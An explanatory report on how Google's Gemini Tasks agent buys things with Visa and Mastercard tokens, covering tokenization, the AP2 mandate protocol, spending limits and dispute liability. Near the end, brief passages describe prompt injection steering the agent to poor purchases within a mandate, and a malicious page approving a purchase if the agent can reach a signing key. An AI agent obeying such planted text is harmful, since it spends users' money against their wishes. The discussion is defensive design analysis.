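# Gemini Tasks purchases with Visa and Mastercard tokens: authorization, spending limits and liability

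## What Google launched and who takes part in a purchase

Gemini Tasks is a mode of Google's Gemini app in which the AI assistant runs errands for its user. It can sort email, search websites and phone businesses, and since 17 November 2026 it has also been able to pay for things it finds in a shop. Gemini pays with a payment token, a number that stands in for the user's Visa or Mastercard number. It uses the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google began in September 2025 for recording and proving what a user authorized an agent, or software acting on their behalf, to buy.

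A person buying online with a card normally chooses the goods, checks the total and clicks to pay. If something goes wrong, banks and shops rely on that click as evidence that the person agreed to the purchase. When an agent chooses the goods and makes some of the clicks, it is harder to tell what the person agreed to, and therefore who should pay for a mistake.

### The announcement of 17 November

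Josh Woodward, the Google vice president responsible for the Gemini app, announced free access to Tasks in six countries and new features that would start in the United States in *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026). *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026), on the trade site PPC Land, lists the countries as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India. Free users get a new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Google expects the change to reach hundreds of millions of people, and the Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users. Google limits free access to adults and keeps Tasks for paying subscribers in a number of other countries, according to its product page, *Meet Tasks in Gemini*.

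The features that start in the United States include card payments, phone calls to businesses, instructions by text message and tasks assigned by forwarding Gemini an email. Some have further limits. For example, Gemini does not place calls in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska, and texting requires a US phone number with an eligible carrier.

Woodward's post doesn't make clear where payment works. It promised "a set of advanced features, starting in the U.S." but never listed them. Rijo counts card payment among them, although he found no geographic limit on payments like those on calling, texting and email forwarding. Google Wallet, the company's app for cards, tickets and receipts, offers some support for his reading. It has a new page called Agents, where people can view and manage what Gemini has bought for them. *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting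 with US profiles* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that Google limits the page to the United States and requires a US payment profile. That limit may not apply to purchases themselves, but Google is unlikely to let Gemini spend money in countries where users can't look up the spending in Wallet. Someone in Tokyo can therefore use Tasks for free but probably can't have it pay with a card yet.

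Wallet reached US iPhones on the same day. *Google Wallet is now available on iOS in the U.S.* (Linarducci, 2026) announced it at the same minute as Woodward's post. The timing was deliberate, because receipts and delivery tracking for Gemini's purchases go into Wallet, so iPhone owners needed the app. They can open the Agents page inside it, but Android users had to use a web browser when Rao and AssembleDebug looked two days later.

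Accounts of Woodward's post also differ on which cards work. Rijo mentions Visa and Mastercard tokens. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), a summary of the same post, says Google is working with American Express, Mastercard and Visa to secure purchases with tokens "on supported cards". Both accounts can be right, because a company may work with a card network for months before that network's cards work in its product, and the phrase "supported cards" doesn't specify which ones do.

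The accounts agree that Tasks works with Visa and Mastercard, but support for American Express is unconfirmed. American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce* reports that American Express has completed "thousands" of payments by agents in tests with AI platforms, and the company offers developers a kit for building more. The platforms are unnamed, however, so the tests do not show that an American Express card works in Tasks. Some Visa and Mastercard cards may not qualify either, since the phrase "supported cards" does not promise that every card will.

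### From Spark to Tasks

Google introduced the agent in May 2026 under an earlier name, Gemini Spark. Android Authority described it at the time as an assistant that would keep working in the cloud after its user had closed the app or shut the laptop. US subscribers to Google AI Ultra, the most expensive plan, got it first, and 9to5Google noted that it carried a "Beta" label.

Google widened access to Spark over the summer, according to its dated log, *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). On 17 June the company began offering Spark in most places where the Gemini app works. The exceptions included Australia, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea, the five countries besides the United States where Tasks is now free. Ultra subscribers in those five gained access on 14 July, but the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria remained excluded. Two days later Google extended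 Spark to US subscribers on the cheaper AI Pro plan.

The Spark name went in October, in stages. A redesign folded the agent into the main Gemini chat, as Li (2026), in *Gemini 'Task' redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app*, reported. The new button on the home screen read "Task", and Kerns (2026), in *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier*, observed that Google had dropped the Spark branding from the interface. By 20 October Fraga (2026), in *Google troca Gems por Skills e transforma o Spark em Tasks*, could report the change of name outright. (Google Tasks, the company's older to-do list, is a separate product. Spark gained a connection to it in June, which has not helped anyone keep the two apart.)

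Before November, Spark had no card of its own to present. In late October, Google still called it an experimental feature in early development. Google's instructions, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, told people not to type payment details into a task. Spark could fill a shopping cart, and Google had designed it to ask before making a purchase, but if a website required a card number, the user had to take control of the browser Gemini was using and enter the number by hand. The tokens give Spark a card to present, which removes that manual step.

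### The parties to a card payment

One of the errands in Woodward's post was buying a USB-C charger. According to Newsroom America's account of the post, Gemini compared several models, asked which wattage and colour Woodward wanted, found a $10 discount code and checked out through Google Pay, which stores cards and passes payment details to shops. Six parties take part in an order like this.

The user describes the errand, can set a spending cap before Gemini starts, approves the order when Gemini pauses for confirmation, and later gets the bill. Google supplies the agent that searches, chooses and clicks, and it delivers the payment details through Google Pay. Google does not make or ship the product, and it does not lend the money.

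The merchant, the business that sells the charger, takes the order, sends the goods and handles returns. It can also refuse to serve agents. By the day of Google's announcement, Amazon had blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from shopping on its site, and United Airlines had announced a policy that restricts agents (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*).

The merchant's bank, called the acquirer, accepts the merchant's request for payment and passes it to the card network, here Visa or Mastercard. The network carries messages between banks and sets the rules they follow in a dispute. Cards are normally issued to the public by a bank, called the issuer, rather than by the network. The issuer's name is usually on the front of the card, and it decides whether to approve the charge.

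To get the charger purchase approved, the merchant sends a request to its bank, which forwards it through the network to the issuer. The issuer checks that the account is open, that the user's credit covers the price and that the charge does not look like fraud. Its answer returns by the same route within seconds. The issuer later pays the merchant's bank through the network, the bank credits the merchant after taking fees, and the issuer bills the user. If the user disputes the charge and the issuer takes up the case, the issuer sends the claim through the network and the merchant's bank to the merchant. A payment reversed in this way is called a chargeback.

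An American Express purchase can involve fewer companies, because American Express is the issuer, the network and the merchant's bank. American Banker reports that American Express calls this a "closed loop" and plans to use data from both the cardholder and the merchant to vet purchases by agents. With Visa and Mastercard, that information is split among several companies.

The issuer keeps its usual relationship with the cardholder, and card points, cashback and purchase protections continue to apply when Gemini does the buying, according to Newsroom America. Google is not one of the banks in this chain. Neither the issuer nor the merchant was present when the user told Gemini what to buy, and an ordinary card message gives them the amount, merchant and card but not the conversation about wattage and colour. If the wrong charger arrives, the banks have the power to reverse the payment,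 but Google may hold the best evidence of what the user wanted. AP2 is an attempt to solve this problem with a record that the other parties can check.

### Three ways to buy through Google

Tasks is only one of the Google features that can now complete a purchase, and their names are confusingly similar.

Agentic checkout is the feature behind the "Buy for me" button. After the shopper finds a product and confirms the total price, an agent places the order with a card saved in Google Pay. As of June 2026, Google offered it only in the United States, in English, at select merchants that accept Google Pay. If the price rises between the shopper's confirmation and the agent's attempt to buy, the purchase does not go through and the shopper is not charged.

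A Gemini chat can also show a plain "Buy" button. According to Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps*, the user asks Gemini about a product, selects a listing with the button, reviews an order in which Google Pay has filled in the card and address, and selects "Pay with GPay". Google excludes some goods, including alcohol and tobacco, which require an identity check. It lists 21 countries and regions for shopping with Gemini, but that list covers searching and comparing as well as buying.

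With Tasks, the user can start by describing what they want and setting a maximum price. Gemini then looks for shops, compares products and works through a website's pages towards the checkout. The user still gets a chance to approve the purchase before Gemini clicks "Buy", but by then Gemini has done most of the choosing. With agentic checkout or the chat button, the shopper picks a particular listing before the software handles any payment.

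Google's help pages for agentic checkout and the chat button are a poor guide to Tasks. Some of their content probably applies, since Tasks also checks out through Google Pay. The rule on promo codes does not, because Google states that agentic checkout doesn't support them, and Gemini found one for Woodward's charger. The price rule may not fit Tasks either. Agentic checkout compares the final price with a total that the shopper has already confirmed. In Tasks, the user sets a maximum before Gemini has proposed a product, so an order can come in well under the cap and still cost more than the user would have accepted for that item.

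Google's advice on mistakes in its other purchase features applies least well to Tasks. Google tells users of agentic checkout to contact the merchant about a wrong item, and it gives much the same advice for problems with an order from the chat button. That is reasonable when the shopper chose the listing and the merchant sent something else. But if Gemini misunderstood the wattage, the merchant shipped what was ordered and has no error of its own to correct. Google may well send Tasks users to the merchant too, but the rule for agentic checkout isn't evidence that it does.

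Google also writes separate terms for each feature. A beta feature lets Gemini operate certain Android apps through their screens, and its instructions, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, include the sentence "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task". Google gives purchases as an example of an unexpected result. It wrote this rule for the Android feature, not for Gemini Tasks, although the rule uses the word "task". Google lists a separate help article for purchases by Tasks, *Make purchases & payments with Gemini Apps*, with its guidance on tasks, schedules and skills.

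## Preparing a card and turning it into a token

Before Gemini can make a purchase, the user needs a Google Account with access to Tasks, a card saved to Google Pay and an address. Anyone who has shopped with Google Pay probably has all three already. But Gemini may not be able to use the saved card, because Google Pay also accepts cards from banks that don't offer tokens.

### What the user needs

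The user can add a card in Google Wallet, on the web or in the app, by entering the card's details and billing address. Google's *Pay on an app or website* advises shoppers to keep at least one card on their account if they want to use the Google Pay button. Google stopped supporting linked PayPal virtual cards in the United States in June 2025 and deleted them from people's accounts, so anyone who relied on one has to save another card.

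Google requires a valid payment method and a US address for agentic checkout, the "Buy for me" feature. Tasks probably has similar requirements, since merchants need a delivery address to ship an order and the Agents page in Wallet already requires a US payments profile, which holds a customer's country, address and payment methods.

Google has published less about which cards qualify. Newsroom America's summary of the announcement names no banks and doesn't mention debit cards, and Google's instructions for agentic checkout require only a "valid payment method". Visa and Mastercard create tokens for both debit and credit cards, so Google could technically accept debit cards for Tasks, but these sources don't show whether it does. This matters to users because a debit purchase takes money straight from a bank account, and US law treats disputed debit charges differently from disputed credit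 charges.

Google has published more about what it requires of banks that want their cards to work for contactless phone payments in shops. According to Google's guide for financial institutions, a bank must sign a non-disclosure agreement and a second agreement with Google, then connect its systems to a token service provider, a company that creates and manages tokens. The second agreement requires the bank to finish that connection within six months of launching Google Pay. These rules cover tokens stored on a device and may not apply to Tasks. Still, if a card already works for contactless payments on an Android phone, its bank supports at least one kind of token, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that Gemini can use the card.

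### From card number to token

To get a token, Google sends the card's encrypted details to the token service provider, which for Visa and Mastercard cards is usually the network. Google also sends information that helps the bank judge the request, such as facts about the device or the age of the account.

The provider then asks the issuer whether to allow the token. The issuer checks that the account is open and the details match, and looks for signs of fraud. It can approve the request at once, refuse it, or ask for more proof that the person adding the card is the cardholder. Banks call these outcomes the green, red and yellow paths. According to Google's developer documentation, other identity checks work in much the same way as its yellow path example, a code sent by text message. Without the issuer's checks, a thief who had bought a stolen card number could add it to their own wallet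 and start spending.

If the issuer agrees, the provider creates the token. It has the same format as a card number, so shops and banks can handle it with their existing systems. The provider stores the token beside the real number in a protected database called a token vault. No formula turns one number into the other, so a thief who steals the token cannot work out the card number from it. Banks often pay Visa or Mastercard to run the vault, and the network then looks up the card number on the bank's behalf. Lyra's *Authentication methods*, a payment company's guide for merchants, describes the issuing bank as the one that tokenizes the card and the only one able to recover its number, which is too narrow for many cards.

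The provider also restricts the token, for example to one phone, one merchant or one company's wallet, and the network will decline a payment that breaks the restriction. A person who uses the same card in two wallets normally has a different token in each. If they lose a phone, the bank can cancel that phone's token without affecting the card or the other token. When a bank replaces an expired card, the provider can often link the existing token to the new card number, so the user doesn't have to add the card again.

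The last protection is a cryptogram, a one-time code that accompanies the token in a payment. When someone pays with an Android phone, the phone calculates the code from a secret key and data that changes with each payment. The network or the issuer can then check the code. A criminal who copies a token and cryptogram from a shop's records can't reuse them, because each payment needs a different code and the shop never had the key needed to calculate one.

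Some Google Pay payments skip these steps. Google gives payment companies two methods, PAN_ONLY and CRYPTOGRAM_3DS. With PAN_ONLY, Google encrypts the real card number (the primary account number, or PAN) saved in the user's account and sends it to the merchant's payment company. With CRYPTOGRAM_3DS, it sends a token and a cryptogram. Checkout.com's *Which Google Pay 3DS authentication methods does Flow support* associates PAN_ONLY with desktop computers and other devices that hold no token, while CRYPTOGRAM_3DS ties the payment to a particular Android device.

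The two methods give the bank different evidence about who is paying. A card number saved in an account shows only that someone could get into the account. Google therefore advises payment companies to "step up" a PAN_ONLY payment by adding a check such as 3-D Secure, where the issuer asks the cardholder to approve the payment with a code or in a banking app. With a token, the issuer has already checked the cardholder during setup and relies on Google to make sure the same person is using the phone.

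The evidence that the merchant's side received a token comes from Google's statement about digital tokens in Tasks. Gemini's checkout through Google Pay does not show this by itself.

### The path of one charge

Checkout.com's *Accept a payment via Google AI* (2026) describes in unusual detail how an order placed through a Google AI product reaches a bank. Checkout.com, which processes card payments for merchants, wrote the guide for shops that want to sell inside a Gemini chat or AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. The guide does not describe Tasks, but much of the path is the same for any online card purchase.

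Google's agent first sends the merchant's server the chosen items and the customer's address. The server replies with the price and shipping options. Google shows the customer a summary, and if the customer changes the address, the server recalculates the total. The customer then approves the payment in Google Pay. Google's agent sends the merchant encrypted payment data, along with any warning signs of fraud. The merchant passes the encrypted data to Checkout.com and requests payment, without its server ever handling readable card data.

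Checkout.com's instructions use the word "token" for several things, including the encrypted package from Google and the temporary token that Checkout.com exchanges it for. The merchant uses the temporary token to request the payment. Neither the package nor the temporary token is necessarily a payment token in the sense of a substitute card number. As of 9 September 2026, Checkout.com supported only PAN_ONLY for these purchases, so the encrypted package contained the customer's real card number. Checkout.com also warned merchants that this method brings no "liability shift", meaning that the risk of a fraudulent order generally stays with the merchant instead of moving to the issuer.

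Suppose instead that the customer's $25 charger order carries a payment token. The merchant's payment company decrypts the package and sends the token, the cryptogram and the amount through the merchant's bank to the network. The network recognizes the number as a token and checks the cryptogram and the limits. It then looks up the real card number in the vault and forwards the request to the issuer, which decides whether to approve the $25 much as it would for any other purchase. On the way back, the network replaces the card number with the token, so the merchant receives the bank's approval but not the card number.

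A merchant may need to recognize a returning customer, or match a refund to the right card, when the same person has several tokens. The networks therefore provide a payment account reference, a code that is the same for every token linked to one card but can't be used to make a payment. Checkout.com passes that reference to the merchant, along with a code for the level of security used in the payment if the network supplies one.

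A charge can fail at several points on this path. Checkout.com mentions expired cards and accounts without enough money. With a payment token, the network can also decline a charge that has the wrong cryptogram or falls outside the token's limits.

Tasks probably did not use Checkout.com's route at launch. That route depends on the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard through which a merchant's server exchanges orders with an AI agent. Newsroom America reported on 17 November that Google planned to integrate UCP into Gemini next. Until then, Tasks presumably works through the merchant's ordinary web pages, so the PAN_ONLY restriction on UCP orders does not necessarily apply to it. The restriction does show that the bank can receive different information for two Gemini purchases, even if both use Google Pay.

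### Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay

An ordinary payment token identifies a card and limits where someone can use it. It was not designed to show whether a person or an AI agent placed the order. A legitimate purchase by an agent can look like fraud because the order comes from a data centre instead of the customer's usual phone, and the software moves through the checkout faster than a person would. A bank that can't tell the agent from a thief's bot may decline the charge.

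Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced Visa Intelligent Commerce a day apart in April 2025. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026) describes the two schemes as similar in structure. Both combine a token for the user's card with a check on the agent's identity and a set of permissions for the agent.

In Agent Pay, an AI company registers its agent with Mastercard, which verifies the agent before letting it make payments. The user then links a card, and Mastercard creates an Agentic Token for that agent. Mastercard built these tokens on the system it already ran for phone payments and for cards that shops keep on file, but each token is also tied to a particular agent and to the permission the user gave it. Someone who copied the token could not simply use it with another agent. Mastercard also designed the scheme so that the merchant and the issuer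 can recognize when an agent made a charge.

Visa Intelligent Commerce also gives the agent a token in place of the card number. The user proves their identity when adding the card to the agent, and can set conditions such as a maximum amount. Before paying, the agent sends Visa the user's instructions and asks for payment credentials. Visa can then compare the attempted charge with those instructions. After the purchase, the agent reports the outcome, which gives Visa and the issuer some evidence if the cardholder later disputes the charge.

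Visa added the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to cover the stage before payment. An approved agent attaches a digital signature to its requests to a shop's website, so the merchant can distinguish it from an unknown bot. A shop that doesn't want purchases from AI agents can use the same signature to block them.

Compared with an ordinary Google Pay token, the main gain for the issuer is more information about the purchase. Suppose a cardholder who has never bought anything at 4 a.m. orders $400 headphones at that hour. With an ordinary token, the bank sees an unusual purchase and may suspect theft. If the charge also identifies a registered agent and a $450 limit set the evening before, the bank has a reason to approve it. If the purchase is later disputed, the bank also knows which company to ask for records.

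The schemes still give the bank only partial information. A charge is easy to check against a $450 limit but hard to check against an instruction to find headphones "good for running." The networks can add information about the order, but someone still has to decide whether the headphones fit the request.

### Which kind of token Gemini uses

Google has not disclosed whether Tasks uses Agentic Tokens, Visa Intelligent Commerce or a more ordinary kind of token. In its announcement, Google referred to working with the networks and to "digital tokens", which could describe any of them. AP2 handles the mandate, the signed record of what the user authorized, and can work with more than one kind of payment credential, so Google's use of it doesn't show which kind Tasks uses.

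Tasks is unlikely to rely only on the tokens used for tapping a phone in a shop. Newsroom America reported that Gemini runs each account's tasks in a separate virtual machine, a walled-off computer simulated on Google's hardware. Gemini can work there while the user's phone is off. A token that needs a particular Android phone to calculate each cryptogram would work poorly with this arrangement. It would also exclude iPhone owners, whose version of Wallet has no tap-to-pay, as Rijo noted. Google could still ask an Android user's phone to take part when the user confirms an order.

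Google could instead use a token stored on its own servers. Visa and Mastercard have long offered these to companies that store customers' cards, and the companies can request a new cryptogram from the network for each payment. Such a token would work for Gemini, but it wouldn't show the bank that an agent was involved. An Agentic Token or its Visa counterpart would also work and would include that information.

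At a shop without a Google Pay button, the buyer has to type in a card number. For these checkouts, Google offers virtual card numbers in the United States, which are substitute numbers that the browser can fill into a shop's form. People can turn them on for eligible cards through Google's Wallet website. Gemini could in principle use one, but Google has not said that Tasks does, and the published example of the charger involved a Google Pay checkout.

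The bank may not be able to see Gemini's part in a purchase, so when a cardholder asks about an unfamiliar charge, it makes sense to tell the bank that an AI agent placed the order.

### Why rewards and purchase protections carry over

A payment token is linked to the user's existing card account. The issuer approves the charge against that account and puts it on the usual statement, so it can award points or cashback as if the user had typed in the card number. The merchant also stays the same, which matters for cards that give higher rewards at certain kinds of shop, because banks identify those shops by a category code in the payment message.

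A user whose card pays 3% cashback on groceries and 1% on everything else should earn $2.40 when Gemini spends $80 at a supermarket with a token for that card. If an AI company instead designed its agent to buy the groceries with the company's own card and then bill the user, the user's bank would record an $80 charge from a technology company and might pay only 80 cents in cashback.

The networks have a commercial interest in avoiding that second design, because AI companies that chose how to pay could steer customers towards a cheaper method or a card of their own. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard wants shopping agents to use tokenized versions of the cards consumers have chosen, which lets consumers keep their rewards. Banks that spend heavily on rewards to make people prefer their cards want the same thing.

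Purchase protections carry over for the same reason. Some cards insure new goods against theft or damage for a few months, or extend the manufacturer's warranty, and these benefits depend on paying with the eligible account. A token doesn't add benefits the card lacks or remove exclusions from its terms. A shop's own loyalty points depend instead on the shop recognizing the customer as a member. Google says agentic checkout doesn't support loyalty rewards, but it hasn't said the same about Tasks.

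### What a token prevents

Tokens mainly help by keeping the reusable card number away from the places where criminals usually steal it. An agent that compares prices across the web may end up at a shop its user has never heard of. If that shop has poor security, or exists only to collect card details, the token's limits and the need for a fresh cryptogram make a stolen token far less useful than a stolen card number. Tokens also reduce the harm if someone tricks Gemini into revealing payment details, as long as Gemini has only the token and not the card number.

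Tokens offer less protection against someone who breaks into the user's Google Account. An intruder who can tell Gemini to buy something and approve the order doesn't need the card number. The network would receive a genuine token and a correct cryptogram, so only other safeguards, such as Google's login checks or the issuer's fraud detection, could stop the purchase.

Fraud protection affects people's willingness to use these services. PYMNTS and the payment processor Worldpay, which both have a business interest in the subject, found that 45% of consumers were comfortable letting an AI agent complete a purchase, while 95% had at least one concern about it. Half of US consumers would trust such purchases more if the protections against fraud were clear.

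Tokens cannot prevent a valid payment for the wrong item. If Gemini orders a 20-watt phone charger for a laptop that needs 65 watts, the order would still pass every check in the payment system if the shop is real, the card is right, the cryptogram is correct and the price is within the limit.

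## Telling the agent what it may buy

The payment system's checks can't show whether the user wanted a 20-watt charger, but AP2 is meant to. Under the rules in its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user approves the terms of a purchase in a signed mandate, which shops and payment companies can check before any money moves.

### Who runs the protocol

Google announced AP2 on 16 September 2025 with the support of more than 60 companies. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* lists American Express, Mastercard, PayPal, Etsy, Revolut and Coinbase among them. Under AP2's original roadmap, version 0.1 would start with the most common cases, such as card payments with the user present.

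Version 0.2 followed on 28 April 2026 and added payments that an agent makes while the user is away. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of buying limited tickets the moment they go on sale. Google donated AP2 the same day to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, which let people log in without a password.

The FIDO Alliance assigned AP2 to its Payments Technical Working Group, which will review and develop Google's text, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. A second group is working on how people can safely delegate actions to agents. DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group and that American Express and PayPal take part. Their involvement improves AP2's chances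 of adoption, because the networks can write rules that fit their own systems. Version 0.2 is still a draft that the group may change.

### What the mandates contain

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle the money. These include the credential provider, which supplies the card details and could be a digital wallet such as Google Pay. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a guide to using AP2 with the Universal Commerce Protocol, describes the Checkout Mandate as protecting the business and the Payment Mandate as protecting the funds.

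Either type can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for an order the agent has not yet found, while a closed mandate approves one particular order.

| Mandate | Main contents | Whose key signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Acceptable items, quantities and merchants | The user's, or that of the company behind the agent | Merchant |
| Open Payment Mandate | Limits on the payment, such as a maximum amount | The user's, or that of the company behind the agent | Credential provider, card network if involved, merchant's payment company |
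| Closed Checkout Mandate | The merchant's signed order | The user's or the company's if the user is present; the agent's if the user is absent | Merchant |
| Closed Payment Mandate | Amount, merchant, card and a code identifying the order | The user's or the company's if the user is present; the agent's if the user is absent | Credential provider, card network if involved, merchant's payment company |

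A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone with the matching public key can check which key was used to sign a record and whether someone altered it afterwards.

Suppose a shop offers the charger for $25. The shop signs the order with its key, and the agent puts the signed order into the Checkout Mandate. The Payment Mandate contains a hash of the order, a short code calculated from the order's contents. If the shop raised the price to $35, the new order would produce a different hash and the check would fail. For the same reason, a thief who stole the Payment Mandate couldn't use it to pay for something else.

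Separating the goods from the payment also protects privacy. The credential provider needs to know that the user approved $25 for this shop, but not what the user bought. The hash lets someone match the two mandates later if there is a dispute. The drawback is that the payment companies can't use the Payment Mandate to notice a charger of the wrong wattage.

The "user's key" may not belong to the user, because AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows two arrangements. In the first, an organization independent of the agent gives the user a digital credential, and the user approves mandates with the key attached to it. In the second, the company behind the agent shows the user the terms and then signs with its own key. The second is easier to set up, but every shop and payment company has to decide whether to trust the company that signs. If Google used the second arrangement for Gemini, the signature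 would show that Google vouched for the user's approval.

In both arrangements, the user approves the terms on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary software without a language model. A company that signs for its users must also prevent the agent from accessing its signing key. Otherwise, a malicious web page could trick the agent into approving its own purchase.

### Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates

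Articles from 2025 describe AP2 using different names. According to *Agents of Commerce*, an Intent Mandate in version 0.1 recorded the rules for a purchase, such as price limits, timing and item attributes. A Cart Mandate recorded approval of the final basket, and a Payment Mandate authorized the payment.

The old and new names correspond only roughly. Version 0.2 splits the Intent Mandate into the open Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods, and the open Payment Mandate, which covers the price. The closed Checkout Mandate replaces the Cart Mandate. The Payment Mandate kept its name, and its closed form is closest to the original. FARIGATE, which sells software that checks mandates, warns its customers that the technical format has changed too.

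In version 0.1, as PYMNTS described it, the agent created an Intent Mandate when the user asked for an item, even if the user would later approve the basket. In version 0.2, an order with the user present needs only the two closed mandates, so the record includes the user's approval of the charger but may omit the request that led to it.

### Approving the final basket

When the user is present, the agent shops first and asks for approval once it has a specific order. AP2's *Flow Examples* lists the steps. For the charger, the agent would fill a basket and the shop would return a signed order. The trusted surface would show the user the details, and the user would approve with a fingerprint or other proof of identity. That approval would produce both closed mandates.

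The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and supplies a payment token. The agent passes the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. If the basket still matches that mandate, the shop asks its payment company to charge the card, and the payment company also checks the Payment Mandate. The agent then gets a signed receipt for the order from the shop and another for the payment from the payment company.

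AP2 adds less here than when the user is away, because the user has seen the actual product and price, much as they would at any online checkout. According to the specification, an ordinary checkout can often replace this procedure, provided the user deals with the shop through software that doesn't rely on a language model.

### Approving conditions in advance

A user who wants to leave before the agent has found anything can't approve a specific order, so they approve conditions instead. The agent must first repeat back what it thinks it should buy. The user then confirms on the trusted surface, again with a fingerprint or similar proof, which creates the open mandates. These contain the agent's public key, so someone who copied them couldn't use them with a different agent.

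When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them together with the open ones. The shop and the payment companies then check the order against the user's conditions. For this check they must use ordinary software that gives the same answer every time, even if they use AI elsewhere.

A shop that isn't sure whether an order meets the conditions can ask for the user to come back and approve the final basket, for example when the request doesn't name a specific product. AP2 lets companies invent new types of condition, but a shop or payment company that doesn't recognize one must treat it as failed rather than ignore it. An unusual condition may therefore stop a good purchase.

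### Two concert tickets for up to $1,000

AP2's documentation mentions a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Suppose that user gives the agent until 6 p.m. on Friday. AP2 has no standard condition for "close to the main stage", so the agent looks at the hall's seating plan and chooses sections A and B.

The open Checkout Mandate then requires two tickets from the list of acceptable ones, sold by the hall's own box office. The open Payment Mandate allows a payment of up to $1,000 to the same box office. Both mandates expire at 6 p.m. on Friday. The following offers show how the checks would work.

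| Offer | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two section A tickets on Thursday for $960, including fees | Passes | It meets every condition |
| Two section A tickets on Thursday for $960, plus $60 in fees | Fails | The final amount is $1,020 |
| One section A ticket on Thursday for $480 | Fails | The user asked for two |
| Two section A tickets and a parking pass on Thursday for $980 | Fails | The parking pass is not on the list |
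| Two section D tickets on Thursday for $400 | Fails | Section D is not on the list |
| Two section A tickets from a reseller on Thursday for $900 | Fails | The mandate allows only the box office |
| Two section A tickets on Saturday for $960 | Fails | The mandate has expired |

The box office checks the tickets and the quantity, and the payment companies check the price. AP2 doesn't require the box office to see the $1,000 limit. This helps the user, because a seller who knew the limit could raise the price to match it.

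An offer can satisfy the mandate and still not be what the user wanted. For example, if the box office uses one product code for all of section A, two seats at opposite ends of the section would qualify. The rules are unclear about whether an order can combine one ticket in section A with one in section B. AP2's matching procedure would accept them as two tickets from the list of acceptable products, but its definition of the list allows only one of those products in an order.

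The example also depends on the box office publishing its product codes before the sale. If it doesn't, the agent has nothing to put on the list and may have to go back to the user when the tickets appear, which would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent.

The agent could also buy twice. The $1,000 limit applies to a single payment, so two orders of $960 would each pass the price check and leave the user with four tickets. AP2 forbids the agent from using the same open mandates for another order unless it has received a signed refusal of the previous one. The credential provider and the network may also reject overlapping orders, but the specification doesn't require this. For repeat purchases, such as a monthly grocery order, AP2 has a separate budget condition that limits total spending.

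The draft also uses inconsistent units for prices. AP2 defines the maximum payment in cents, so a $1,000 limit should appear as 100000, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. Two companies that followed different parts of the document could disagree about a user's limit by a factor of 100.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard and Google developed a related standard, Verifiable Intent, which ties the cardholder's identity and instructions to the resulting purchase in a tamper-resistant record. Fourez (2026) announced it on 5 March in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* and described it as aligned with AP2. Mastercard published the specification for anyone to use and later gave it to the FIDO Alliance, whose payments working group is developing it alongside AP2.

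AP2 and Verifiable Intent overlap because both use signed records of what the user allowed. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 sets out how agents, shops and payment companies communicate the user's permission, while Verifiable Intent gives them a common way to prove it. With Verifiable Intent, an issuer could check a cardholder's signed spending limit instead of relying on the AI company's private logs.

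Verifiable Intent can also work without AP2. Mastercard planned to build it into Agent Pay and designed it to work with other payment networks. A purchase through AP2 doesn't necessarily carry a Verifiable Intent record.

### What a signature proves

Suppose the user with the 65-watt laptop sees "USB-C charger, 20 watts, $25", glances at the price and approves. The closed Checkout Mandate is good evidence that the user agreed to buy that charger from that shop, but it contains nothing about the laptop.

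The AP2 specification deliberately doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants, and its privacy principles treat the user's conversation with the agent as sensitive information to protect. The mandate helps the shop prove that it sold what the user approved, but the user would need the chat history to show that the agent misunderstood.

The problem is greater when the user is away, because the agent writes the conditions it must later meet. If it wrongly decided that section B was close to the stage, tickets in section B would pass every check. The user might catch the mistake when the agent reads the conditions back, but "sections A and B" won't mean much to someone who has never been to the hall.

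AP2's documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which someone plants text on a web page or in an email to make an agent do something its user did not ask for. The mandate's conditions are meant to limit the damage. The agent shouldn't be able to spend $5,000 or buy from a shop the user excluded, but a planted instruction could still steer it to the worst tickets that satisfy the mandate, at $999.

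The specification supports the claim that an agent can't easily go beyond the approved terms if the shop and the payment companies carry out their checks. An agent can stay within those terms and still buy something the user doesn't want. Google's *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (May 2026) makes a stronger promise to shoppers, that mandates "ensure the agent is always acting on your behalf".

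### What Google has confirmed for Gemini Tasks

Google announced in the same post that it would bring AP2 to its own products, starting with Gemini Spark, the earlier name for Tasks. Rijo confirms in a report on the November launch that Tasks now uses AP2. Google has not said publicly which mode Tasks uses, whose key signs the mandates or whether Verifiable Intent is involved.

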